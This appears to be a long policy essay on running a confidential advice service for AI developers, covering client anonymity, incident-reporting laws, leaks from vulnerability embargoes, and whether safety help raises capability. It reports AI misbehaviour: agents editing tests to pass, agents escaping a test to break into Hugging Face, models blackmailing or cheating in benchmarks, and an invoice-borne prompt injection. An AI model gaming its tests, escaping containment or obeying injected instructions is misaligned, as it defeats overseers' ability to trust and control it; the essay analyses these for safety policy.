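Funders have influence long before any court case. Reason's *Academic Hackers* notes only that some people wondered whether Defense Department money made Carnegie Mellon less willing to fight the subpoena. SEI still depends on the department, which renewed its contract for another five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*. A government-funded safety service would face similar doubts and could not easily disprove them. Money from a large AI laboratory might be worse, since the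 laboratory competes with some of the clients.

The Tor researchers also wanted to give a talk, a motive that has little to do with police or money. People who study AI failures build careers by publishing them, and a client's strange new fault could be the best material an adviser sees all year. A contract that forbids publication helps, but it does not stop someone from mentioning "a case I heard about" in conversation.

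Just Security's *The FBI Should Stop Undermining Norms Before They Take Root* (2015) recommends that response teams stay outside the control of police and intelligence agencies, and publish when and how they cooperate with those agencies. The service could adopt both rules from the start. It could also promise to contest any demand for a client's name and to tell the client about the demand where the law allows. The service might still lose in court, but the client would know what it had promised to do.

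### Working out the client from the question

Sometimes the question is enough to identify the client. Suppose 400 developers could plausibly have written to the service, and the bookkeeping start-up reveals three details about itself. Its agent runs on a particular open-weight model, which 1 in 10 of the developers use. It makes accounting software, as do 1 in 8. Its agent works overnight with nobody watching, as do 1 in 5. If the details are independent, so that having one makes a developer no more or less likely to have another, the expected number of developers with all three is

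$$400 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{8} \times \frac{1}{5} = 1.$$

Each detail on its own would leave at least 40 candidates.

The result is an average, so another developer may also fit by chance. If the details are distributed randomly among developers, someone picking at random from those that fit would choose the start-up about 63 per cent of the time. One more detail, shared by 1 in 4 developers, would raise that to nearly 90 per cent.

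Real details are often related. If accounting companies tend to choose the same model, knowing that a client is an accounting company and which model it uses narrows the field less than multiplying the two fractions suggests. But an observer may start with a rumour. Some users guessed that Z.ai had made Ox Alpha before the company confirmed it. The field is also much smaller for developers that train large models. If there are only 20 of them, a detail shared by 1 in 10 leaves two candidates.

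The client can give less specific answers. If it says only that it uses "a mid-sized open-weight model", as half of the developers do, and makes "business software", as a third of them do, the three details leave about 13 candidates instead of one. The service could also send the client an evaluation to run on its own computers and ask only for the count, such as 7 runs in 200 in which the agent edited a test. This is far safer than sending logs, which contain many file names, customers' names and traces of programmers' habits.

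Blurring the details works for common faults, because the adviser needs few of them. For a fault nobody has seen, the model, the training method and the exact instructions may all matter. The outside experts most able to help are also the most likely to recognise the system, because they know who is building what. A service that called on outside experts, as the first CERT did, would have to decide each time whether a better answer justified showing the question to another person.

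### Ways to protect a name

With anonymous intake, a client could write through Tor and collect the reply with a random code. This also protects the service, because attackers have less reason to break into a system whose operators cannot identify its users, according to Bentham's Gaze. But the 2014 attack targeted this kind of arrangement, and evidence of looking up the service's address might be enough to harm a developer that nobody knows exists. Tor fixed the flaw used in that attack. It also planned to move users from three entry guards to one, which would have cut the 18 per cent in the calculation above to 6.4 per cent. Preventing attackers from comparing traffic at both ends of a chain remained an unsolved problem, according to arma.

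Anonymity is also hard to keep during a long conversation. The client may have to pay, speak on a call or send a file, and each of these can reveal its identity.

A service that knows its clients could instead keep no records, so that it would have none to hand over. NASA does something similar when it returns the slip that bears a pilot's name. But advisers give poor advice if they can't recall their earlier work with a client, and a court can order staff to testify about what they do remember. Deleting files on a fixed schedule is normally lawful in the United States, but deleting them to frustrate an investigation can be a crime. The service would need to set its schedule before any trouble arises and suspend it if a court orders it to preserve evidence.

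Lawyers offer stronger protection for a narrower set of conversations. In American law, attorney-client privilege generally protects what a client tells a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. Since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a case about an accountant, courts have sometimes extended the privilege to specialists who help the lawyer understand the facts. A start-up could therefore hire a lawyer, who would hire the service. This protection could fail if the founder mainly wants working code. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over a security company's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had helped commission it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, such as the agent's logs, and it usually does not cover the client's name. It also does not apply if the client is using the lawyer to commit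 a crime.

The service could also keep the client's identity separate from its questions. A separate organisation, perhaps a law firm or a trust, would check who the client is and assign it a number, and the adviser would see only the number and the question. If the organisation and the adviser each had a 5 per cent chance of disclosing what they held, and the two risks were independent, both would disclose in 0.25 per cent of cases. That is below the 1 per cent at which the founder in the earlier example would stop asking. The risks would not be independent if one court had power over both, so it would be better to put them in different countries. Even then, the separation would not protect a client whose identity the adviser could work out from the question.

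For an ordinary client, a split of this kind combined with blurred details and early deletion seems the best of these options. It keeps someone available to ask the client further questions, and no single leak would identify the client. It would probably not satisfy a developer hiding from a government, which can compel witnesses, watch networks and wait.

### Legal duties to report

Legal reporting requirements also override secrecy. The table lists the main reporting duties in California and the European Union that could affect a client.

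| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as a systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
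| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Flaws that attackers are already using, and severe security incidents | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |

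SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). The law covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A California Legislature analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state said this did not meet the threshold for a report. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws with incident reporting,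 according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the EU, the duty on makers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, so developers of these systems need to check the current timetable. The Cyber Resilience Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of mandatory reporting to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A European CERT that also ran a confidential advice line would therefore receive both compulsory reports and private questions about the same products.

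Most of the clients in this account would have nothing to report. The bookkeeping start-up did not train its model, its agent's editing of tests has injured nobody, and no attacker is involved. Weapons projects fall outside the EU AI Act. But if an attacker began hijacking the start-up's agent with hidden instructions, the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting duty could apply to software the start-up sells in Europe.

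These duties fall on the developer, and the service can keep a client's secret while the client reports. But SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and a developer that sees only odd behaviour may not discover the incident until an adviser explains what the behaviour means. Asking for help could therefore start the 15 days, and some clients might prefer not to ask. Before clients describe the problem, the service should tell them about this risk, and it should help them write the report if one is due.

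A report to California is partly confidential. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public-records requests but lets officials share them with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. The state must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. Members of the public may also report incidents, so the state's rules would allow an adviser who lost patience with a client to report one, though doing so might break the service's promise of confidentiality.

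An employee who asks for help on their own has less protection. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed that group. The law protects disclosures to public authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to act, but not to a private advice service.

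### Whether to warn people in danger

Suppose a client mentions that its agent has gained control of a hospital's drug pumps, and says it does not intend to tell the hospital. Other professions have faced this conflict between keeping a confidence and preventing harm. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. Nobody had warned her or her family. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The American Bar Association's model rules permit lawyers to break a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, but do not require it. No court appears to have decided whether an AI adviser has a duty like the therapist's.

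The objection is that people who fear exposure will stay away, and then nobody can advise them or warn anyone else. Some evidence for this comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted compulsory duties to warn, and estimated that these duties increased homicides by about 5 per cent. The figure is uncertain because states differ in many ways that affect homicide, and a company asking about software differs greatly from a patient in therapy. The effect on trust could be weaker for companies, which already expect some exceptions in any contract, or stronger, because they take legal advice before they speak.

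The trade-off depends on how many dangerous clients the exception would scare away. Let $h$ be the share of them that advice alone would make safe, $w$ the share of the remainder in which a warning would prevent the harm, and $d$ the share that would never ask if the exception existed. The exception prevents more harm than absolute secrecy if

$$(1-d)\,[\,h + (1-h)w\,] > h.$$

If advice works for 80 per cent of these clients and a warning would stop half of the remaining cases, the exception is worthwhile only if it deters fewer than 1 in 9 clients. If advice works for only half, the exception is worthwhile if it deters fewer than a third. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the exception must deter fewer clients when the service is better at persuading them.

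The service should still make an exception for imminent death or serious injury. Staff who knew that a hospital's pumps were failing would probably break a promise of secrecy anyway, and clients can plan around a written rule more easily than around an adviser's conscience. The rule should apply only when the danger is specific and the client has refused to act, and the service should publish it in full before anyone asks for help. It should not cover general worries about a reckless project, because almost any undisclosed developer could fear that it would apply to them.

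Anonymity makes the exception less effective, but still useful. A service that doesn't know its client's name can't tell the police who the client is, but it may know enough to tell the hospital to disconnect its pumps.

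## How warnings shared in confidence have leaked

A warning about failing drug pumps needs to reach only one hospital, but if the fault lies in a model that hundreds of companies use, the service has many more people to tell. It must also protect both the client's name, which would hurt the client if leaked, and the technique that triggers the fault, which would endanger everyone who runs the model and has not yet protected it. Premise 3 therefore also depends on whether a group of companies can share technical knowledge without it spreading further, which software companies have been trying to do for decades.

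### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security companies details of flaws, usually about two weeks before the patches come out. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and use the time to prepare their products to block attacks. Until 2025 the details could include a proof of concept.

That summer attackers broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The dates below come from Outlook Business's *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Says Chinese APTs Exploited ToolShell Zero-Days Weeks Before Patch* and Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

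| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A Vietnamese researcher demonstrates the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin, and Microsoft learns of them |
| 24 June | Microsoft notifies MAPP members |
| 3 July | Microsoft sends members a second notice |
| 7 July | Microsoft sends a third notice, and the earliest known attacks begin |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches, which turn out to be incomplete |
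| 18 July | A wave of attacks leads to the first public reports |
| 21 July | Microsoft releases the final fixes |

The attackers took over more than 400 servers. Microsoft blamed two groups that it links to the Chinese state and a third group based in China. The Chinese government denied involvement.

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the Trend Micro unit that runs the contest, said the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in the programme had used its information to build the attack. The timing supports this, because the attacks began a day before the patches were released, so the attackers could not have worked out the flaws from the patches. But the information could also have leaked from the researcher, the contest's organisers or Microsoft's own staff, who had all known about the flaws since May. ProPublica reported that August that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain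 SharePoint. The attackers could also have found the flaws themselves. Childs is not a neutral witness, because his employer was one of the organisations that knew about the flaws.

Microsoft investigated but does not appear to have published a finding that any member leaked the flaws. It later restricted the programme, from which Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had "evidently found some" leaks, but Microsoft could have restricted it on suspicion alone.

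The restrictions apply to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members, including about a dozen Chinese companies, no longer receive proof-of-concept code. They get a general written description, and only when the patch comes out. This limits what a dishonest member could leak, but it also removes the head start the programme was meant to give them.

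### China's reporting rules

Chinese rules in force since 1 September 2021 require the maker of a network product to report a flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

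Chinese security companies seem to be under pressure to report flaws in Microsoft's software to their government, even though the 48-hour duty, read literally, does not require it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many companies build into their own software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A member in this position may fear its own government more than the consequences of breaking its promise to Microsoft.

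The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives officials much less advance knowledge, because it covers only flaws already under attack.

### Earlier leaks from the programme

Microsoft did establish one leak, and in May 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Windows Central describes the leaked material only as a major Windows exploit. The flaw was in Remote Desktop, which lets people control a Windows computer from elsewhere. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2012, and within days attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised in the code the test data he had written for his own report. The code could crash a computer but not take it over.

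This leak was traceable because the data was distinctive. A service could make leaked warnings traceable too by giving each recipient a slightly different version. That would deter careless members more than spies, who can use what they learn without publishing it.

In 2021 Microsoft also suspected at least two Chinese members after attacks on Exchange, its email server. It considered changing what it shared with members in some countries, but made the change described above only after the SharePoint attacks.

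### CERT/CC's drafts in 2003

In March 2003, someone using the name "hack4life" posted several unpublished CERT/CC warnings to Full Disclosure, a public mailing list about security. CERT/CC had sent them in confidence to the vendors of the flawed products. One warning concerned Kerberos, a widely used system for checking who is logging in to a network. In June, the same person posted another CERT/CC draft, about programs for reading PDF files, before its planned publication date.

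CERT/CC's staff recognised the leaked text as their own messages to vendors. The leaker might have worked for a vendor or broken into a vendor's computers, and nobody seems to have publicly identified the person. The drafts described products and did not identify the sites that had asked for help. CERT/CC kept sending advance warnings to vendors because the vendors still had to write the patches.

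### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in processors that let one program read memory belonging to another, including passwords. On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported the first of these flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm. They and a few large technology companies agreed to publish the flaws on 9 January 2018.

The embargo held for seven months, then broke six days early, apparently by accident. Programmers had to change the core of Linux, the operating system on most servers, and they do that work in public. The size and urgency of the changes made outsiders curious, and in late December an AMD engineer gave them a strong clue to the cause by explaining on a public mailing list why AMD's chips did not need one of the changes. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed it the next day.

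Limiting early warnings to a small group also caused problems. Intel told some large customers early, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, but it did not tell the US government, which learned of the flaws from the news. CERT/CC did not know either. In its first public note, it advised people to replace their processors, but it soon withdrew that advice. Smaller cloud companies had to pool what they could find out while their largest competitors already had fixes in place. OpenBSD's developers, whose operating system is known for its security, also got no warning.

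Intel's choices are understandable, since every additional recipient made a leak more likely, but those left out included the official body responsible for advising everyone else. A confidential AI service that warned only the largest laboratories would repeat this mistake and leave out its own clients.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs much of the web. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a server. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing a different problem.

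PHP's security team suspected that an attack was possible but could not find one, and every proposed repair had drawbacks. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stalled repeatedly. Ferreira (2026) notes in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that only a small group of maintainers knew about the problem. Nobody has reported a leak from this group, but it failed to fix the flaw, which the foundation calls a "structural failure".

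On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack that it had found with an OpenAI model. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. For most of the next ten weeks, the secret stayed among these companies and PHP's maintainers.

It could not stay there until the release, because the maintainers publish only source code, and most people get PHP from someone else. Volker Dusch, an engineer who worked on the fixes, said in an interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), that others needed to prepare, including Linux distributors that package the software for their users, large hosting companies, and firms such as Cloudflare that filter attacks before they reach a website. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) cites a board member of the foundation who said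 that close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo by the end.

The release was due on Thursday 22 October, but the embargo failed on Tuesday afternoon, when the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating on public forums. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes one person who posted them so that other users could prepare for an urgent update. This person had heard the news from a contact and did not know about the embargo. Others were leaking the news too.

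The numbers contain no technical information, but people learned from them where to look. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes Clint Gibler of OpenAI as saying that people "everywhere" immediately began hunting for the flaw and trying to write attacks. The maintainers released the patch a day early. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working and deleted it, but copies had already spread.

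The distributor Chainguard published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before the new release time. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user still waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that other companies in the group had confirmed attacks, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in such cases. The board member said the group had seen only unsuccessful attempts. Barnes sides with the foundation and points out that somebody is always probing, so attempts alone cannot justify ending an embargo.

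Barnes is probably right that one distributor should not have acted alone. But Lorenc's defence also describes how Chainguard found the flaw, which matters more for future embargoes. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, before it had any details, Chainguard found the same problem using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. If Lorenc's account is accurate, a hint that a serious flaw existed was almost as useful as a description of it.

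Attackers may also have known about the flaw before the public did. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers circulated. Amazon recorded an attempt that day, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Someone told in confidence may have leaked the flaw, or an attacker may have found it independently.

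The damage is still hard to judge, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that 24 firewalls had been compromised and a network linked to the US government had been broken into. The attacks did harm, but the reported break-ins came after the patch was available, so they don't show that keeping the secret for one more day would have prevented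 much.

### OpenAI's plan for the next flaw

On the day of the release OpenAI published a plan for handling similar flaws, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. The maintainers and a few researchers confirm the flaw, then write a fix and test it, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need a head start, such as distributors and hosting companies, begin to prepare.
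3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the schedule are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps people install the patch.

Early access depends on what an organisation does to protect others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. The maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only what it needs for its job, such as signs of an attack to look for in network logs or a working proof of concept. The group reconsiders the schedule if the information leaks or attackers start using the flaw.

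The plan is sensible, but it is close to what the group did with PHP and leaves the hardest problem unsolved. OpenAI is asking others how long an embargo should last and how to weigh early notice to many people against the risk of a leak. It also warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". The third stage would be a problem for a confidential AI service, because some clients would stay away if they expected it to bring in the government before warning most of the people at risk.

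### How the risk grows with each recipient

Suppose each recipient has a probability $p$ of leaking the secret, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ recipients leaks it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent for 10 recipients, 55 per cent for 80 and 63 per cent for 100. A large group can therefore be more likely than not to leak even when each recipient is quite trustworthy.

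Judging by Microsoft's programme, 1 per cent is probably too high for companies like its members. Microsoft had sent out roughly 200 monthly batches of warnings by July 2025, and about 80 companies belonged to the programme in 2021. If each member had leaked 1 per cent of the batches, more than 100 batches would have leaked. The public knows of one established leak and two suspected ones. Counting all three, $p$ would be about 1 in 5,000. The true figure could be much higher, since a spy who uses a warning quietly may never be noticed. It would probably also be higher for small AI companies that have never worked under an embargo.

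Leaks are also not fully independent. If a dozen members would pass on a warning only because the same government demanded it, they add one shared risk rather than twelve separate ones. Restricting the whole group, as Microsoft did, removes that risk more efficiently than vetting each member.

The risk of a leak also grows with the time that recipients must keep the secret. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in any week. Telling 100 companies at the start of a ten-week embargo gives 1,000 company-weeks of exposure and a 63 per cent chance of a leak. Telling 5 companies at the start and the other 95 only in the last week gives 145 company-weeks and a chance of about 13 per cent. This is the best argument for telling companies in stages, as OpenAI proposes. But PHP's maintainers did roughly this, and the secret still leaked in the last week.

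There is also a less obvious problem with circles of middling size. Let $b$ be the benefit of warning one company and $L$ the cost of a leak. The value of telling $n$ companies is then

$$nb - L\,[\,1-(1-p)^n\,].$$

Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance ($p$) of leaking the secret, and a leak does 150 times as much harm as warning one company does good ($b$). Telling 40 companies then does net harm of about $10b$, while telling 300 does net good of about $157b$. The first recipients add most of the risk, because the secret has probably leaked already by the time the service reaches the last ones. When recipients are all alike, it is best to tell either nobody or everybody, which is one reason some people favour publishing at once. This doesn't hold when one recipient can protect many others. If the model's maker can fix the fault for all 300 companies, warning the maker alone is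 worth far more than $b$.

### Warning others about a client's fault

Suppose the bookkeeping start-up reports something worse than an agent that edits tests. A phrase hidden in an invoice makes its agent obey whatever instructions come next. The service tries the phrase on its own copy of the same open-weight model and finds it works there too. About 300 other companies have built agents on that model, and the service wants to warn them without exposing the start-up or the phrase.

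The start-up is easier to protect. The service can reproduce the fault in its own agent, which reads emails instead of invoices, and describe that experiment in the warning without using anything from the start-up's files. It can also send warnings on a fixed monthly date, which makes it harder to connect a warning with a problem the start-up's customers noticed the week before. Waiting leaves other companies exposed for longer, so the service should be willing to send urgent warnings immediately. If the fault appears only in the start-up's system, the service cannot reproduce it elsewhere, but there may be nobody else to warn.

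The phrase is harder to protect. The service should probably start by telling the model's maker, the companies that host the model, and the developers of the most popular software for building agents. That might be five recipients, and together they could block the phrase for most users. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance of a leak would be 5 per cent. The service could send the other companies a precaution that doesn't include the phrase, such as requiring a person to approve any payment that an agent starts after reading a message from outside.

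Even from that warning, a skilled reader can work out which model to attack and roughly how. Chainguard needed only one night with a similar hint. The service should assume that a warning to 300 companies will start a race between attackers and the companies applying the precaution, and should send it only when the precaution is ready and easy to apply. Testing each company's agent remotely would not keep the phrase secret either, because the company could record what the service sent.

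An embargo also needs an end date, which for software is usually the release of a patch. But old copies of an open-weight model stay in use even after a correction. If no reliable repair exists, the service has no obvious time to publish, and the chance of a leak rises the longer it waits. Software disclosure institutions don't fit well here either. For example, OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and refers people who find them to other channels.

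Undisclosed developers also make it harder to keep a warning confidential, because the service needs to know who receives it. An anonymous client cannot show that it protects other people or can keep a secret, so it would fail two of OpenAI's three tests for early access. The service could show the warning to anonymous clients when they log in with their codes. But an attacker could open an anonymous account just as easily, so anything the service sends to all its anonymous clients is effectively public.

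## Separating safety help from help with capability

An anonymous account could belong to anybody, so the service has to consider what its advice would do for its worst client. Premise 4 is that the service can lower risk without a large capability gain. A capability gain here is an increase in what a client's system can do as a by-product of safety work. Only the increase that the service causes should count. If a client would have found the same fix alone a month later, the service has given that client a month's use of a better system. The gain is close to zero if anyone can look the fix up.

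### Why safety work can make a system more capable

Customers and people worried about accidents both want an agent that reliably does what it is told. Suppose the fraud group's agent takes 20 steps to build a fake shop and gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then succeeds in $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ of its attempts. If an adviser helps the group raise the rate for each step to 99 per cent, that fraction rises to $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. The model has learned no new facts and would get the same mark in an exam, but the group gets more than twice as many working shops from the same number of attempts.

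The standard historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked more like a backflip.

With a language model, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score $r$. It usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

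$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model until it produces answers that score well.

OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3 and published the results in 2022. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the RLHF models also made things up about half as often. The training made the models both safer and easier to sell, and OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT later that year. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls a gain in capability from a safety technique a "capability externality" and gives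 RLHF as an example.

People still disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that the effect was small, partly because developers had other ways to make chatbots useful. Critics hold RLHF partly responsible for the race that followed ChatGPT. They disagree mostly about what companies would have done without RLHF. Similarly, the hardest thing to know about a client is what it would do without the help.

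### Whether safety and capability scores move together

Recent tests have found that safety and capability are only loosely connected, so the most capable models are not necessarily the safest.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two exams, one covering many school and university subjects and the other graduate-level science, and compared each model's rank on these exams with its rank on other tests. They later repeated some comparisons on about 40 models. In the table, 1 means that the more capable model always did better or behaved more safely, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the more capable model always did worse.

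| Test | About 20 models | About 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail customer-service tasks | +0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

More knowledgeable models were better at the work, but in the first group they were also somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. The differences between the two groups are small enough to be due to chance. Models from different companies often had similar exam results but different safety scores, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety, although the exams may not have measured some differences in ability.

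Other benchmarks also suggest that more capable models aren't necessarily safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the company's smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI attributes much of the cheating in hacking tests to how developers train a model, including its alignment training, "and not just raw capability".

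Some safety scores rise with capability, and the scoring method can be the reason. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether recordings of agents show something unsafe. The headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with the broader exam, but the share of harmless recordings that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The headline score is also easy to exploit, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

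A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with one of the weakest results in the science exam, got the best score of the 18 models. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried and failed. An adviser who made the fraud group's agent more reliable would make it less safe by this measure.

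A developer can also improve a safety score without changing the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect marks in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) because their makers' filters blocked every harmful request before it reached the model. Such a filter adds almost nothing to the client's capabilities, but anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

These comparisons are encouraging, but they compare different models, whereas an adviser helps change a single model. The exams would also not detect the fraud group's improvement from 36 to 82 per cent. Wang and colleagues did look at task success and, after allowing for exam results, found no clear link between it and the three safety benchmarks that most of the models completed. But with about 19 models, they could reliably have detected only a strong correlation, of roughly 0.6 or more.

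Studies that change a model and test it again are more useful to the service. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's pretraining data to make it better aligned, which had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, concludes that training for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general progress would predict. So a developer can sometimes make a model much safer without making it much more capable. This seems most likely when the fault is a willingness to do harm. Correcting poor work, as with the agent that edits its tests, also makes the model more capable.

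Clients will mostly ask about poor work by their AI systems, because it costs them money. Some precautions make a product slower or less useful, a drawback known as the safety tax. A client that came for a better agent may ignore advice to have a person approve every payment. Demand would therefore be highest for the help that most increases capability.

### Six kinds of help

Safety help can be misused even if it adds nothing to a model's abilities. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods serve whoever chooses the aims. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 questions that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A state-backed client that wants more reliable refusals may be trying to withhold bomb-making instructions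 or the history of a massacre, and an adviser could give the same technical answer in either case.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the related argument that techniques giving people finer control over an AI system lower the chance that the system acts against them, but raise the chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Neither work argues for stopping alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of how others could misuse their methods, and an adviser could make a similar assessment before answering a difficult question.

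The table therefore rates capability gain and misuse separately. Nobody has measured either for a confidential service, so the ratings are estimates.

| Kind of help | Likely capability gain | Misuse risk | What the adviser must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| General good practice | Close to none, if already public | Low | Nothing |
| Containing an incident | Close to none | Low | What the agent can reach, and recent logs |
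| Testing behaviour | Small | Low to moderate | Only the results, if the client runs the tests |
| Monitoring tools | Small for the agent, larger for an owner who can now run more agents | Moderate | Sample logs |
| Repairing training data or rewards | Moderate to large | High | Data, reward code, training records and sometimes weights |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Small to moderate, if they reveal hidden abilities | High | The working model, often with its safeguards off |

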